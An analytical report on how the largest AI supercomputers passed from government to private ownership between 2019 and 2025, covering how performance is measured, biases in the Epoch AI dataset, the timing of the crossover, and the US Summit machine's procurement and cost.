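# The crossover from government to private ownership of the largest AI supercomputers

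## What an AI supercomputer is and what it means to own one

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised processors on one site, with fast links between them, that can train a large AI model. In 2019 the most powerful one known was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus at more than 50 times Summit's performance.

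A government that owns a supercomputer knows how large it is and who works on it, and can decide what runs there. When a company owns the machine, the government needs other ways to get that information, such as asking the company or passing a law that requires it to report, and other ways to influence how the machine is used. Visibility is what a government knows about the size, location, ownership and use of the machines. Leverage is what it can get the owners to do or stop doing. A government can have some of both without owning any of the hardware.

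### Chips, campuses and machines

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. An AI chip is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 or Google's TPU. For less familiar processors, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, support for the low-precision number formats that AI uses, and a record of having trained a notable model. China's Sunway OceanLight was one doubtful case, because its more than 100,000 processors are mainly general-purpose but can also handle 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues included it after some hesitation, and it ranks first on their list for June 2021, so a judgment about what counts as an AI chip can determine which machine was the largest in the world.

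Pilz and colleagues also had to decide where one machine ends and the next begins. They count all the AI chips on one continuous site, or campus, as one machine. Counting only the chips in a single building would split up machines that fill several neighbouring halls. Using a fixed radius of a few miles would require exact locations, which are often missing. The most natural test would be whether the chips can train one model together, but that depends on network details that owners almost never publish.

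The campus rule counts each site separately, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly spread single training runs over several sites. A company's largest supercomputer may therefore have less computing power than the company can use to train one model.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the dataset, distinguishes a "GPU cluster", meaning many AI chips on one campus, from an AI supercomputer, whose chips also have high-bandwidth links between them. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The two are hard to tell apart from public reports. Turning a cluster into a supercomputer is also fairly cheap, since Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading an inadequate network costs roughly 10 to 20 percent of the price of the machine. "Cluster", "machine" and "AI supercomputer" can therefore refer to the same thing.

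To enter the dataset, a machine must also have at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest machine running at the time it first starts up. This threshold rises as the performance of the largest machine increases, and by March 2025 it was the equivalent of 2,000 H100s.

### Measuring a machine

Performance is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. In these comparisons, a machine's performance is the theoretical peak of one chip multiplied by the number of chips.

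Take a cluster that Meta, the owner of Facebook, built with 24,576 H100s. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of the university's own cluster, explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the numbers that are zero. Without the shortcut the speed halves, to about 989 trillion. Then

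24,576 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

or about 24 billion billion operations every second. Anyone who used the figure with the asterisk would make the same machine look twice as large.

No real training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Pilz and colleagues assume that a large run gets about 40 percent of the theoretical figure. They also note that the gap varies by chip, citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which judged AMD's MI300X less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite a higher peak, because of the AMD chip's software. Peak performance is also a poor guide to how well a machine can run a finished model, which depends heavily on memory speed. NVIDIA's H20, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but roughly matches it on some of that work. The peak remains the usual measure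 because calculating it requires only the type and number of chips, which are often the only facts an owner discloses.

A figure in FLOP/s also needs a number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. One third might be 0.3333333333333333 in a long format and 0.333 in a short one. Shorter numbers take less memory and computation, so the same chip can process more of them per second. An H100 peaks at 67 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 989 trillion with 16-bit and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit. AI training can work despite the extra rounding, so developers have moved to shorter formats. They mostly used 32 bits until the 2010s, switched to 16 late in that decade, and seemed to be moving to 8 by 2025. Pilz and colleagues compare machines at 16 bits by default because 92 percent of the machines in their analysis support that format.

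Because such figures are hard to picture, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing the machine's performance by that of one H100. This helps only if the number format is stated. Frontier, another US government machine at Oak Ridge, comes to 14,566 H100-equivalents in the paper by Pilz and colleagues, which divides by the H100's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's documentation for the dataset lists Frontier at 7,283 because it divides by the H100's 8-bit speed. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas Frontier's AMD chips run no faster. By the 8-bit measure, Summit comes to about 1,750 H100-equivalents, which would have been too small for the dataset if Summit had been a new machine in March 2025.

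The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI supercomputers. Since 1993 it has ranked machines by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a precision that suits scientific simulation but that AI training does not need. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score close together on that test, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But Eagle has H100s and Fugaku has no AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues put Eagle almost seven times ahead at 8 bits. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that also has no AI chips, entered the list in first place in June 2026. On a companion test that allows shorter numbers, it came fourth, with less than half the score of the US government's El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that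 it was still first in November. Entry is also voluntary, and companies have little reason to take a machine off paying work to run the test. All of the top five in November were in public research centres, so someone who followed only this list might think that governments still owned the largest AI computers.

### Owner, operator and user

A single machine can involve up to four parties: the owner of the chips, the owner of the building, the operator, and the user whose work the chips carry out. At a national laboratory one institution may fill most of these roles, but in the commercial world they are often split among different companies.

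Epoch AI defines the owner of an AI supercomputer as whoever owns the hardware inside the data centre. Suppose a property firm builds a data centre and leases it to a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet. The cloud company buys and installs 20,000 H100s, pays a contractor to run the site, and rents the whole cluster for three years to a start-up that trains language models. People in the trade might well call the cluster the start-up's, but the dataset would list the cloud company as the owner. If a defence ministry rented the cluster instead, it would decide what the chips ran, but the cluster would still count as privately owned.

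Much of the AI industry works like the start-up in this example. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that xAI, until Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company devoted purely to developing AI that owned most of the computing power it used. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with enormous stocks of chips, but the parents also need those chips for other things. Public machines have outside users as well: Epoch AI lists government, universities and industry as the users of Frontier. Figures for who owns the world's AI chips therefore don't show who uses them, and a government or a university can rent chips it does not own. However, renting more than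 a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can cost more than academic researchers can afford, according to Pilz and colleagues.

The separation of roles makes it harder for a government to see what is happening, because each party holds only part of the information. In the invented case, the property firm would know the address and the cloud company would know the number of chips, but only the start-up would know in any detail what it was training. Outsiders find it even harder to get this information. Epoch AI studies large data centres from satellite and aerial images and warns that these may not make clear who owns the chips or who uses them, although building permits sometimes help. A cluster's location does not establish who owns it either, because a company based in one country can own a cluster in another.

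That work on data centres also uses a wider unit than the campus. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. The largest "data centre" and the largest "AI supercomputer" can therefore be different things, even when the same organisation reports both.

Pilz and colleagues sort owners into three classes:

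- **Private:** a company owns the machine.
- **Public:** a government body or a university owns it.
- **Public/private, or mixed:** owners from both sectors share it, or a private project received more than 25 percent of its funding from a government.

The last rule depends on who paid for the project. If the ministry in the example had paid 30 percent of the cost of the cloud company's cluster, the cluster would count as mixed instead of private, even if no official ever used it. Read literally, the definitions also class a private university's cluster as public and a state-owned telephone company's cluster as private. The "private" label therefore needs some caution in countries where the state owns large companies, because the government may easily be able to use or control those companies' machines.

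### Two meanings of "crossover"

People who say that AI supercomputers have passed from governments to companies may mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

The crossover can be defined in two ways. One uses aggregate share, the fraction of the total performance of all machines in a dataset that a class of owner holds. Under this definition, the crossover comes when the companies' share passes one half. Under the other, it comes when the single largest machine belongs to a company.

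The sector with the largest AI supercomputer does not necessarily hold most of the computing power. If a government owned one machine of 100 units and companies owned twelve machines of 10 units each, companies would hold 120 of the 220 units, or 55 percent, but the government would still have the largest machine. If the owners were swapped, a company would have the largest machine and governments would hold most of the computing power. The first case is closer to how the two sectors tend to build. Pilz and colleagues observe that governments usually build a few systems for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens, because it has to serve its users as well as train new models.

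The two crossovers are also relevant to different questions. First place is most relevant to who can train the most demanding model on a single site. The share of total computing power is more relevant to who could run AI for large numbers of people or carry out many experiments at once, and to how much of a country's computing power its government would miss if it looked only at its own machines.

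Mixed ownership complicates comparisons of both total share and first place. If companies hold 48 percent of the total, governments 42 percent and mixed owners 10 percent, companies are ahead of governments but lack a majority. If a mixed machine ranks first, the top spot is neither public nor private. The number format matters most for first place, because some chips speed up more than others when they use shorter numbers, so one machine can lead at 8 bits and another at 16.

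Gaps in a dataset's coverage, meaning the share of existing machines it captures, also affect the two measures differently. A single very large cluster that its owner kept secret could change the date when a company took first place. Many missing mid-sized clusters would not change that date but could substantially shift the aggregate share. In the current record, companies gained their majority of the total and their hold on first place at different dates.

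## The Epoch AI dataset: companies' share rises from 40 to 80 percent

The best evidence on how total computing power is divided between companies and governments is a study that Pilz and colleagues released in April 2025. The four researchers, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, built their own dataset because they could not find a suitable public one. Most companies do not take part in the TOP500. Analysis firms such as SemiAnalysis track commercial clusters, but they sell their data to subscribers, focus on current systems and usually do not publish their methods.

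Pilz and colleagues found that companies held less than 40 percent of total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and machines with mixed owners made up the small remainder. These figures measure 16-bit performance. Rating each machine in whichever of the common AI number formats it runs fastest raises the companies' 2025 share to about 85 percent. In a workshop abstract of the same study, Pilz and colleagues round the 2025 public share to 20 percent.

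These figures are all shares of the machines in the dataset, which account for only 10 to 20 percent of existing AI computing power. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how machines got into the dataset and which ones are missing.

### How a machine gets into the dataset

Pilz and colleagues ran the same Google searches for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, using terms such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", and kept the first 10 to 30 results of each search. They also searched year by year for individual countries, with terms such as "Albania AI supercomputer". This gave them more than 20,000 web pages. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pull out the name of every cluster on a page and any chip count given for it. After merging duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand. A member of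 Epoch AI's staff then rechecked more than 500 of the entries, mainly the very large machines, the Chinese ones and the outliers.

Besides searching the web, Pilz and colleagues took machines with AI chips from the TOP500 and used Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, benchmark results, a chip rental marketplace and industry newsletters. The TOP500 reports processor cores instead of chips, so they divided the number of cores by the number in one chip. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong. The paper omits their method because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been taken down or replaced with malware. According to Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) in *GPU Clusters*, the public download leaves out the names and links for Chinese machines and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Outsiders therefore can't check those entries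 individually.

The rule that a new machine must have at least 1 percent of the leader's performance became much stricter over the period. Summit had 27,648 V100 chips, so about 280 V100s were enough to qualify in 2019. By March 2025 the minimum was 2,000 H100s, almost 60 times as much computing power. A university that bought 500 V100s in 2019 and replaced them with 500 H100s in early 2025 would have a cluster about eight times as fast, but only the old one would have qualified. The rule keeps data collection manageable, but the shares therefore describe large machines and leave out a growing number of smaller ones, whoever owns them.

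The full dataset had 825 entries, and Pilz and colleagues removed 355 of them before calculating the shares:

- 99 fell outside the definition, 85 of them because they were too small;
- 92 were possible duplicates, meaning that the authors saw more than a 25 percent chance that the machine was already in the dataset under another name;
- 36 were spread over several sites, or might have been;
- 15 were too doubtful to count as likely to exist in the form described;
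- 113 were still only planned in March 2025.

That left 470 machines, of which 389 had started up in 2019 or later and 81 earlier. When an owner replaced or expanded a machine, the old entry dropped out of the totals on the date the new one started, so that the same chips would not count twice.

The single-campus filter probably removes more company machines than public ones. Pilz and colleagues found it especially hard to tell from company reports whether a group of chips was on one campus. For example, they left out the clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, because Amazon did not say whether each was on a single site. The problem seldom arises when a national laboratory builds one machine in one hall.

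### Growth of the leading machines and growth of the total

The companies' share rose because they added computing power faster than governments and universities did. Two pairs of growth rates measure this difference and are easy to confuse because the figure for companies is 2.7 in both.

Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend line to the performance of the largest machines in each sector, leaving out those with mixed owners. The performance of the companies' leading machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9), doubling about every 8 months. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6 to 2.2), doubling about every 13 months. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

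The other pair of growth rates covers everything each sector has installed, and Epoch AI puts them at 2.7 times a year for companies and 1.8 for the public sector. The shares depend directly on only these two rates. Pilz and colleagues report that companies increased both the number and the size of their machines. If companies had built larger flagship machines but cut back on the rest, the first pair would have shown a wide gap even though their share of the total hardly changed.

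The growth rates for total installed performance fit the published shares reasonably well. If the companies' total grows 2.7 times a year and the governments' total 1.8 times, the ratio between them grows 2.7/1.8 = 1.5 times a year, or about twelvefold from January 2019 to March 2025. The published shares imply a smaller rise, from 40:60 to 80:15, which is eightfold, or 1.4 times a year. Rounding could explain most of the discrepancy, since true rates of 2.65 and 1.85 would round to the published figures and produce a ninefold rise.

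### More chips or better chips

Companies could have pulled ahead of governments by buying better chips or by buying more chips. In an appendix, Pilz and colleagues separate these two sources of growth for the leading machines. The figures below are the factors by which each quantity grew per year between 2019 and March 2025. Performance is measured in each machine's fastest common number format.

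| Yearly growth factor | Leading company machines | Leading public machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Performance per chip | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Hardware cost | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| Power requirement | 2.16 | 1.31 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the growth in performance, which is about 3.0 for companies (1.83 × 1.65) and about 1.9 for the public sector (1.11 × 1.75). The companies' rate is higher than the 2.7 above because these figures also include gains from shorter number formats. The whole gap between companies and the public sector comes from the number of chips. Performance per chip grew slightly faster in public machines, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

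At these rates, compounding over six years would give the companies' leading machines almost 38 times as many chips, and the public ones not quite twice as many. The interval for growth in the public chip count runs from 0.89 to 1.38, so the data are compatible with no growth, a factor of 1. The companies' interval, from 1.65 to 2.03, is well above 1. The same pattern appears in 8-bit performance, where Pilz and colleagues start the trend only in mid-2021. The chip count grew by a factor of 2.14 a year for companies and 1.20 for the public sector, while performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.48 in both.

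So governments kept up in technology, replacing old chips with much better ones, but the number of chips in their leading machines grew only slowly, while the companies' largest machine had 200,000 by March 2025. The cost row supports the same conclusion, but it is less precise, because the owners of most machines disclose no price and Pilz and colleagues think a typical estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

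The paper gives a commercial explanation for the difference. The large government machines of 2019 served many scientific fields, and their budgets grew slowly. In the early 2020s companies began to train models that they could sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. These attracted investment, which paid for larger clusters and better models, and those attracted users and more investment. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the breakdown above, since a surge of money would mainly increase the number of chips. But the paper does not test it against other explanations, such as public procurement rules, which might also have slowed governments down.

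### When companies passed half

Pilz and colleagues plot the ownership shares from 2019 to 2025, but in the text they give figures only for the first and last years. Finding when companies gained a majority means working out what happened in between.

The simplest way is to use odds, meaning the companies' total divided by the public total. At 40:60, the odds at the start of 2019 were about 0.67. If they grew 1.5 times a year, then after *t* years they stood at

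0.67 × 1.5^*t*,

which reaches 1 after one year. On this estimate companies drew level at the beginning of 2020. The slower rate implied by the shares themselves, 1.4 times a year, gives spring 2020 instead. The starting share was also somewhat below 40 percent, which would push the date back by a few more months. Mixed machines add a further small delay, because drawing level with governments does not yet give companies a majority.

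For most machines, the dataset gives the date of the first public report as the start date. Pilz and colleagues expect that date to be a few weeks to a few months after the machine came online, a delay that hardly matters over six years.

A larger problem is that the total grew in jumps, which a smooth curve doesn't show. Pilz and colleagues count 1.88 × 10^19 FLOP/s in China at the end of 2021 and put China's share at about 40 percent at the start of 2022. These figures imply a total of roughly 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole dataset. Frontier, a single US government machine that started up later in 2022, had 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 30 percent of that total.

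By then, companies would have held between 65 and 69 percent on the smooth curve, depending on which of the two growth rates is right. Adding Frontier alone would have cut that to between 50 and 53 percent. Companies were also starting new machines in the same months, so the actual drop would have been smaller. Still, companies could have gained a majority around 2020 and come close to losing it two years later. The 2020 estimate is best read as the point where the two trends cross, and it would be uncertain by a year or two either way even if the dataset were a perfect sample.

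### How much the missing machines matter

The dataset is far from a perfect sample, and its coverage is uneven. Pilz and colleagues checked their count of chips against public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many the largest companies had acquired. Some of these estimates are rough and a few contradict one another, but the differences in coverage are too large to come from bad estimates.

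| Chips or owner | Estimated number that exist | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 830,000 | 20 to 37% |
| Google's TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| NVIDIA H20 (made for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |
| Meta (H100s) | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft (H100s) | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14 to 25% |
| Apple (H100s) | 180,000 | none | 0% |

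Companies that sell chips like to publicise the clusters their customers build, but Google mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres in these years and had little reason to report more than a few of them. The missing TPUs alone outnumber all the AI chips in the dataset by about two to one. Coverage is better for the machines behind the largest models, but Pilz and colleagues could still match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a machine in the dataset.

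This comparison covers only companies, and Pilz and colleagues have no similar estimate for governments. They think their dataset probably covers government machines "much better", because governments tend to be more open about their projects. That is plausible for a national laboratory that announces a machine years in advance and submits it to the TOP500. It is less obviously true of military and intelligence agencies, which have good reasons to hide what they own, and of Chinese state centres. China stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022, after the US government had restricted trade with several Chinese supercomputing centres and suppliers.

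How much this matters can be worked out without knowing the coverage of either sector, only the ratio between them. Call that ratio *r*. If the dataset captures 30 percent of public computing power and 20 percent of the companies', *r* is 1.5. Then

true odds = odds in the dataset × *r*.

In 2019 the company-to-government odds in the dataset were 40:60. Multiplying by 1.5 to adjust for a modest difference in coverage gives 60:60, so companies would already have held half of the total that year. The next table shows the results for other values. It excludes mixed machines, so the 2025 share in its top row is 84 percent rather than 80. The dates assume that the odds grew by a factor of 1.5 every year, including before 2019, where the study doesn't measure a trend.

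| How many times better the dataset covers public machines | Companies' share in 2019 | Companies' share in 2025 | Companies reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal coverage) | 40% | 84% | early 2020 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 89% | start of 2019 |
| 2 | 57% | 91% | 2018 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 2017 |

The date of the crossover is therefore sensitive to differences in coverage. The gap in coverage between governments and companies that would move it outside the study period is smaller than the gap between Meta and Microsoft. If Pilz and colleagues are right that they cover governments much better than companies, then companies probably held a majority before 2020, and perhaps before the dataset's main period begins.

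The finding that companies held a majority in 2025 is much more robust. It would be wrong only if the dataset covered companies more than five times as well as governments. Pilz and colleagues estimate their coverage of eight major companies at about 15 percent, so the dataset would have to be missing more than 97 percent of public computing power. The majority also does not depend on any one machine, although Pilz and colleagues warn that with such low coverage a single addition can noticeably change the distribution. Colossus makes up about 16 percent of the performance in the dataset, and without it companies would still hold about 76 percent.

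The companies' true share in 2025 could be as high as about 97 percent. This estimate is based on the assumptions that the dataset includes every public and mixed machine and that overall coverage is 15 percent, so all the missing machines belong to companies. The true share is probably between 80 and 97 percent. That range leaves the governments' share uncertain, from about a seventh of the total to only 2 or 3 percent.

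#### Whether the bias stayed the same

If *r* is the same in 2019 and 2025, it cancels out when we compare the two years. The odds rise eightfold in the dataset, from 40:60 to 80:15, and by the same factor in every row of the table above. This is a good reason to treat the shift toward companies as real, even though the shares themselves may be wrong.

Pilz and colleagues call the shift "a large and robust effect" and add that their data may even underestimate it, because companies are less likely than public owners to publish information about their machines. The first claim holds up well, but the second needs a qualification. If companies consistently published less, the data would miss part of their share in 2019 as well as in 2025. With equal coverage, their share rises by 44 percentage points. If the dataset covers public machines three times as well as company machines in both years,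 the true rise is 27 points, from 67 to 94 percent. The dataset would then understate the companies' share in both years but overstate how many points it gained. It would understate the shift in the odds of company ownership only if companies became more secretive relative to governments over the period.

That may have happened, because as AI models became valuable, companies had more reason to hide from competitors how much computing power they had. Google and other large firms were also deploying more of their own chips, which the dataset barely covers. If *r* rose from 1.5 in 2019 to 4 in 2025, the true odds rose about twentyfold.

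But the dataset may also have missed more of the companies' machines in the early years than in the later ones. The 2019 shares rest largely on machines from before that year, and for 2016 to 2018 Pilz and colleagues cut their list of Google search terms by about 80 percent. A thinner web search gives more weight to the TOP500, which includes many government machines but few from cloud companies. The team also found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far above the later trend, and could not tell whether these were the largest in the world until 2021 or whether the search had missed others. By 2023, however, a company that built a huge cluster could expect plenty of press coverage. The growing secrecy of Chinese state centres would also exaggerate the rise in the companies' share, by removing public machines from the later years.

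If *r* fell from 3 to 1.5 for these reasons, companies' share rose from 67 to 89 percent, and the odds rose fourfold instead of eightfold. *r* would have to have fallen by a factor of eight to account for the whole rise. The evidence doesn't suggest a change that large, but a change by a factor of two or three in either direction is possible.

The only check on coverage over several years is for China. Pilz and colleagues compared their figures with estimates of the country's total 16-bit performance from the market research firm IDC. Their coverage fell from 14 percent at the end of 2020 to 10 percent at the end of 2023, then doubled to 20 percent over the next year. The comparison does not separate companies from state owners, and it starts too late to test the 2019 figures, which are the most doubtful.

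### Updates since 2025

Epoch AI kept updating the dataset after the study. By September 2025 it had changed the name from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters", because the dataset covered more than AI supercomputers in the strict sense. In that version Pilz and colleagues still gave the companies' share as 40 percent in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, and estimated coverage at 10 to 20 percent as of March 2025. Epoch AI updated the dataset again on 13 March 2026, according to its *AI data centers*.

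Epoch AI has built a newer database from this one. It began with 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, as described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and covers each in much more detail. Because it selects sites for their size, it can show how large the biggest have become, but not what share of the total governments and universities still own. Epoch AI's published figures for public and private shares end in 2025, with companies at 80 percent.

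## Summit, the government machine that led in 2019

At the start of 2019, companies held almost 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset, but the largest machine, Summit, belonged to the US Department of Energy. It ran at Oak Ridge from June 2018 to November 2024. It took up about as much floor space as two tennis courts, according to Data Center Knowledge, and could draw 13 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. It had 4,608 servers, each with two IBM processors and six NVIDIA V100s, for a total of 27,648 AI chips.

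A V100 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so Summit's performance was

27,648 × 125 × 10^12 ≈ 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

About 3,500 H100s would match Summit. Pilz and colleagues also list it at 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second in their table of leading machines, but a footnote in their paper gives 3.5 × 10^19. The footnote must be ten times too high, because it puts Colossus at 2.0 × 10^20, less than six times as fast as Summit, while the sentence above it puts Colossus at more than 50 times as fast. A specification sheet from the chipmaker NVIDIA, *Introducing the World’s Most Powerful Supercomputer*, rates Summit slightly lower, at 3.3 × 10^18, and at 2 × 10^17 for 64-bit operations, or 200 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second).

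### How the government bought it

The Energy Department bought Summit through a joint purchase by three of its laboratories. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fact sheet *Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne, and Livermore (CORAL)*, the laboratories published a single request for proposals on 6 January 2014 and received the bids six weeks later. More than 100 of their experts judged the bids. Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs so that the department would not depend on one technology at both sites while the field was changing quickly. Oak Ridge signed its contract with IBM that November, according to the laboratory's announcement, *Oak Ridge to Acquire Next Generation Supercomputer* (2014). Livermore chose the same combination of IBM processors and NVIDIA chips for a sister machine, Sierra.

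The V100 went on sale in June 2017, more than two years after the department had committed itself to NVIDIA's chip. The Next Platform's *Details Emerge On “Summit” Power Tesla AI Supercomputer* points out that a buyer who orders this early can hardly predict the exact machine that will arrive. In 2014 the laboratories expected Summit to deliver 150 petaflops and draw at most 10 megawatts. The finished machine delivered 200 petaflops and drew 13 megawatts.

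A large, early order gives the customer some say in what the supplier builds. The laboratories set the requirements for the whole system and chose between competing designs. It is less clear how far they shaped the V100 itself, since the fact sheet covers the system, not the chip's design. But the department clearly mattered to NVIDIA as a customer. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta, IBM POWER9 Land Contracts For New US Government Supercomputers* treated the order as a test of whether NVIDIA could win repeat business in supercomputing after its first big contract. Governments had less influence later, when companies were buying far more chips than governments did.

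The process was also slow. Almost four and a half years passed between the request for proposals and Summit's first day of operation. According to Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), the company's next research cluster went from a shared document to a working machine in about a year and a half. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because its cluster started with far fewer chips than Summit had. Still, it gives some support to the idea that procurement, as well as money, held governments back once the technology and the market began to move faster.

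### What it cost

Summit's price has to be estimated, even though it was a public purchase. AnandTech reported $325 million for Summit and Sierra together. Epoch AI's dataset assigns $200 million to Summit, assuming both machines cost the same per unit of performance. The split matches their chip counts, 27,648 for Summit and 17,280 for Sierra. The dataset's inflation-adjusted figure for Summit is about $220 million, while Pilz and colleagues give a rounder $200 million in 2025 dollars. Data Center Knowledge gives up to $280 million for Summit alone, but that includes maintenance and every option in the contract.

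Any of these would have been a low price for Summit. Based on the number of chips and typical prices, Epoch AI estimates that its hardware should have cost about $600 million. Other Energy Department machines also cost less than Epoch AI's estimates, though the gap is smaller. Aurora, a later machine at Argonne, has an estimated cost of $940 million and a reported cost of $500 million. For Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the figures are $200 million and $146 million.

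Pilz and colleagues suggest that public projects often get larger discounts on hardware. This is a guess about public projects in general, and the figures don't include what the department paid for a V100. A discount seems likely for a customer that orders tens of thousands of chips before they exist. But the cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, which is the size of the gap for Summit.

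### What the government could see and decide

Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the number and type of chips in each Summit server, the memory and the network layout, so an analyst in 2018 could have worked out Summit's 16-bit performance in a minute, using the calculation above.

As the owner, the government also decided who would use the machine. Through CORAL, it bought two very similar computers for different purposes. Sierra went to Livermore, one of the laboratories that simulate nuclear weapons now that the United States no longer tests them underground. Summit was used for civilian research at Oak Ridge, which described it as "dedicated to open science" and ran it as a user facility, a publicly funded installation where outside researchers can apply for time. The 2014 contract announcement said Summit was expected to work on scientific problems for government, universities and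 industry.

### What companies had

Companies were also building large machines, but they disclosed much less about them. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a computer with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores, built exclusively for OpenAI, and ranked it among the five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers. It did not name the type of GPU. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) complained about the missing specifications and, using the TOP500 list, could only place the machine somewhere between the 38-petaflop Frontera system at the University of Texas and a much larger US government machine. Epoch AI believes the GPUs were V100s, based on press reports citing unnamed industry sources, which would give the machine 36 percent of Summit's performance.

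Google connected its TPUs in large blocks called pods. Kumar (2020), in *Google breaks AI performance records in MLPerf with world's fastest training supercomputer*, described a system of 4,096 third-generation TPUs with a peak of just over 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. On paper it was only an eighth as powerful as Summit. Google called it the fastest based on its results in MLPerf, a voluntary industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train certain standard models. The system trained four of them in under 30 seconds each. A year later a pod of 4,096 fourth-generation TPUs reached 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Wang and Selvan (2021), in *Google demonstrates leading performance in latest MLPerf Benchmarks*.

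The table compares some of the larger company machines of these years with Summit, at 16 bits.

| Machine | Running or announced | AI chips | Share of Summit's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research cluster | 2017 (uncertain) | 22,000 V100s | 80% |
| Eni's HPC5 | February 2020 | 7,280 V100s | 26% |
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI | May 2020 | 10,000 GPUs, probably V100s | 36% |
| Google's TPU v3 system | July 2020 | 4,096 TPUs | 12% |
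| NVIDIA's Selene | November 2020 | 4,480 A100s | 40% |
| Google's TPU v4 pod | May 2021 | 4,096 TPUs | 32% |
| Tesla's training cluster | June 2021 | 5,760 A100s | 52% |

Eni, an Italian oil company, owned a large machine with AI chips in 2020, so not all large private machines of this kind belonged to AI developers.

The comparison already depended on the number format. The V100 runs no faster with 8-bit numbers, but its successor, the A100, runs twice as fast, so Selene rises from 40 to 81 percent of Summit's speed if each machine uses its fastest format. China's OceanLight passed Summit in 2021, so a public machine still came first at 16 bits. In the fastest-format ranking, however, Epoch AI's dataset has a company machine, Fire-Flyer 2, in first place by August 2021. It is listed under the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and led OceanLight by only a few percent.

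### Whether Summit really was the largest

The first row of the table is the most important, but the information in it was not public in 2019. Meta revealed the cluster in January 2022, in a single sentence of its announcement of the successor. HPCwire's *Facebook Parent Meta's New AI Supercomputer Will Be 'World's Fastest'* (2022) noted that the company had "quietly detailed" the older machine. For years, the public record did not include a company computer with four-fifths of Summit's performance. Fewer than 6,000 additional V100s would have made it larger than Summit.

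Meta's cluster may even have been the largest in the world before Summit. Meta wrote that it designed the cluster in 2017. Epoch AI assumes it started on 1 October 2017, only because that is the middle of the half-year after the V100 came out, and on that basis ranks it first until June 2018. If this is right, the US government took first place from a company in 2018. The evidence is thin, however. Meta gave 22,000 as the number of chips in 2022 and did not say how many it had installed in the first year. It could have added thousands later.

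Google is even harder to place. Wang and Selvan wrote in June 2021 that fourth-generation pods were already "widely deployed throughout Google data centers", but they didn't say how many were at each site. Under the campus rule, four of these pods on one site would have beaten Summit, and six would have beaten OceanLight. Beating Summit with the third-generation systems of 2020 would have taken about eight. Google had the money and the chips to put that many on one site, but no published source shows that it did.

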